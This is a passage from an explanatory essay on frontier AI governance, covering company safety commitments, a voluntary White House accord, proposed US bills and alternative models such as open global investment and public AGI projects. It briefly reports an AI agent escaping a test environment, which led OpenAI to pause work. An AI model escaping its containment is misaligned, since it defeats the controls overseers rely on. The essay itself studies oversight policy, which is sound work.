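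OpenAI said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027, so OpenAI may already need to ask whether Anthropic qualifies. But OpenAI would have to judge whether its closest competitor was careful enough to deserve its help, and it could nearly always find a reason to say no.

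The promise has some legal standing because, as Not For Private Gain explains, the restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the Charter as the principles it follows in carrying out its mission. How the promise would work is not public. OpenAI's directors could consider shareholders' losses if they treated the choice as a business decision, but not if they treated it as a safety decision. In a more recent statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race, because the collaboration would be temporary.

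#### Anthropic's scaling policy

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

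The company's stated reason was the racing argument. If careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do useful research at the frontier. This argument is good if only the first AGI matters, but weaker if any model could cause a catastrophe, because then a pause makes the company's own model safer whatever its rivals do.

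OpenAI's framework also contains a conditional promise. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, both can keep their promises while racing. To avoid this, they need a way to check on each other and a reason for one of them to hold back first.

In the same month, Anthropic risked losing a large customer by refusing on principle to drop its limits on military use, though it would no longer promise to risk its place at the frontier.

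#### What Anthropic told investors

According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October prospectus, the company would carry out only one part of Amodei's September plan alone, bringing in embedded evaluators. The rest would have to apply across the industry. By his account, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A month later, Amodei told lawmakers that a full version of this, without human involvement, would be "dangerous". The two statements are compatible if he thinks each company has to keep pursuing it until a law stops all of them. They also suggest that investors shouldn't expect Anthropic to give up recursive self-improvement voluntarily.

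Anthropic has since done a little more alone than the prospectus implied. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that it delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

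OpenAI also stopped work on its own in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but neither company has published how far its delay set it back. As far as outsiders can tell, both kept their place among the leaders. This suggests that a developer can sometimes hold back alone, though none has yet tried a pause long enough to put that place at risk.

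### Calls for common rules in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It is unusual for so many people to ask for limits on their own work, especially when many of them probably own shares that would lose value.

Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported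 the general direction.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support him up to a point, but a joint slowdown is different from a pause by one company. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies may need permission to slow down together.

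On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The agreement has no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises, which would help when one company's promise depends on what the others do. But a company that disliked its auditor's findings could still leave the agreement.

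#### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. He wants Congress to require five things:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training.
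- Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei does not think companies should be left to regulate themselves. Even if most of them behave safely, he wrote, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

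On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

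They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. The measure is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But a developer can make a model much better at hacking or research through later training, or by giving it tools, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent those improvements.

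At the time of these appeals, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to reporting cited in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

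#### Are the big companies writing rules for themselves?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell only one family of models, while the many companies that make small custom models can't. For example, a $50 million testing programme would be about 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion a year, but would bankrupt most startups.

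This is a serious objection to rules that cover every developer, but a weaker one to rules that cover only frontier developers. The first FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, sets requirements by developer size, with the strictest for the largest, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Leaving small developers out also carries a risk, because anyone can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

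A speed limit raises a different worry about fairness. If the law limits how fast each company may improve, it favours the leader, because challengers can't catch up. If it sets the same ceiling for everyone, the leader has to stop there while the others close the gap. Amodei's outline could lead to either version, but OpenAI's thresholds look more like a ceiling. A ceiling would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI if either reached it first, so their support for a ceiling would be better evidence of sincerity than their support for a limit on the rate of improvement.

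### What the law could do instead

A law that made both companies wait would move them to the bottom row of the table, where they earn the same profits with a third of the risk. Like full liability, it would bind companies that have no mission. But most current proposals would still leave important decisions to the people who run the companies.

| Approach | What a careless developer would face | What would still depend on its own governance |
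| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Penalties for breaking its own safety framework | How strict the framework is |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent checks, and possible blocking of dangerous models | What counts as safe enough in most cases |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Much of what happens before a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government standards, evaluators and limits on pace | Honest reporting, and most decisions until the rules start |
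| Bostrom's open global investment | Whatever rules the host government sets | Most decisions about building and selling AGI |
| Public or international project | Possibly no place at the frontier | The project's own decisions about safety |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws already in force, and it depends heavily on company governance. It can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so writing a vague framework is less risky than writing a demanding one. OpenAI's stricter promises, for example, are in a separate policy that the law does not directly enforce. The law is therefore most useful when a company's leaders are already willing to make substantial promises.

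#### Three federal bills

The three federal proposals go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check developers. These organisations would need access to a company's records and staff, so a company that hid problems from its own board could probably hide some from them too.

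The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they were used internally or released. The evaluators might catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the model was released. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources that go into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people, so they would pay for more of the harm that outsiders now bear.

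Timing is the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, by which time Clark thinks AI might already be improving itself without human help. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also portrays politicians as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until the measures took effect, the public would still depend on what companies chose to do.

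The bill may not become law. It has one Republican sponsor, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to developers and that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). If the government takes that view, it has more reason to care how developers are governed.

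An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. To address this, Amodei proposes combining limits at home with tighter controls on chip exports, better protection of model weights, and talks with China. How long a law can safely delay American models depends on how far behind the next competitor is. If export controls kept Chinese companies two years behind, American ones could slow down by several months and stay ahead. If the gap were only three months, a law that delayed every American model by six could let a Chinese company take the lead.

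### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in private companies but spreading their ownership around the world. In his open global investment model, people and governments everywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. He notes that the present system already roughly fits this model, and Anthropic's stock market listing has brought it a little closer.

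He has three main reasons. Countries already have well-tested laws to protect property, whereas a new institution for AGI might fail under pressure. Foreign governments with shares in the leading company would have less reason to resent it or race against it. And the plan requires little of the people who now hold power, so they might accept it.

Shared ownership could also weaken the race between companies. In the table, an investor who owns the same fraction of both companies receives the same total profit in every row. Such an investor has no financial reason to want either company to race, and a good reason to want both to wait. But this works only if these investors have influence. At Anthropic the founders hold most of the general votes, so a foreign pension fund could share in the profits with little say over safety.

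Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there are several, competition limits what any careful company can achieve. A single company would have no domestic rival, and the government could help it by buying its shares, restricting its competitors' access to chips, or letting it take them over. But it would also have enormous power, and customers and staff could no longer leave for a more careful competitor.

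This model depends on well-governed companies more than the alternatives do. Bostrom wants boards to meet more often and have their own resources for oversight, and he thinks a public benefit charter would give directors more room to sacrifice profit. He also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. But in Delaware they would first have to own enough shares, and they would rarely win.

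### A public or international project

Governments could instead build AGI themselves. Some proposals call for an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others call for an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which governments set up to run communications satellites. A public project would not need to please investors. If it were the only project allowed to develop frontier AI, it also would not lose customers to a less careful company.

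But a national project could make the race between countries worse. Rivals would have no share in its profits or control, and might see it as a weapon. Bostrom points out that Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. He also doubts that voters would really control the project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

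An international project would be fairer, and it is the only option here that could directly end the race between countries. It would also be the slowest to set up, because governments would have to agree on who paid, who ran it and how to stop companies from competing with it. No international body runs a frontier AI project today, and no government is publicly known to run one. If AGI is only a few years away, companies may build it before a treaty is ready.

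Neither kind of public project would remove the need for good governance. Either would probably hire many of the same researchers and buy computing power from the same companies. Its managers might want to beat a foreign rival or meet a president's deadline as much as any chief executive wants to raise the share price. Somebody would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough for work on it to continue, and testers would still need a way to reach that person when their managers wouldn't listen.
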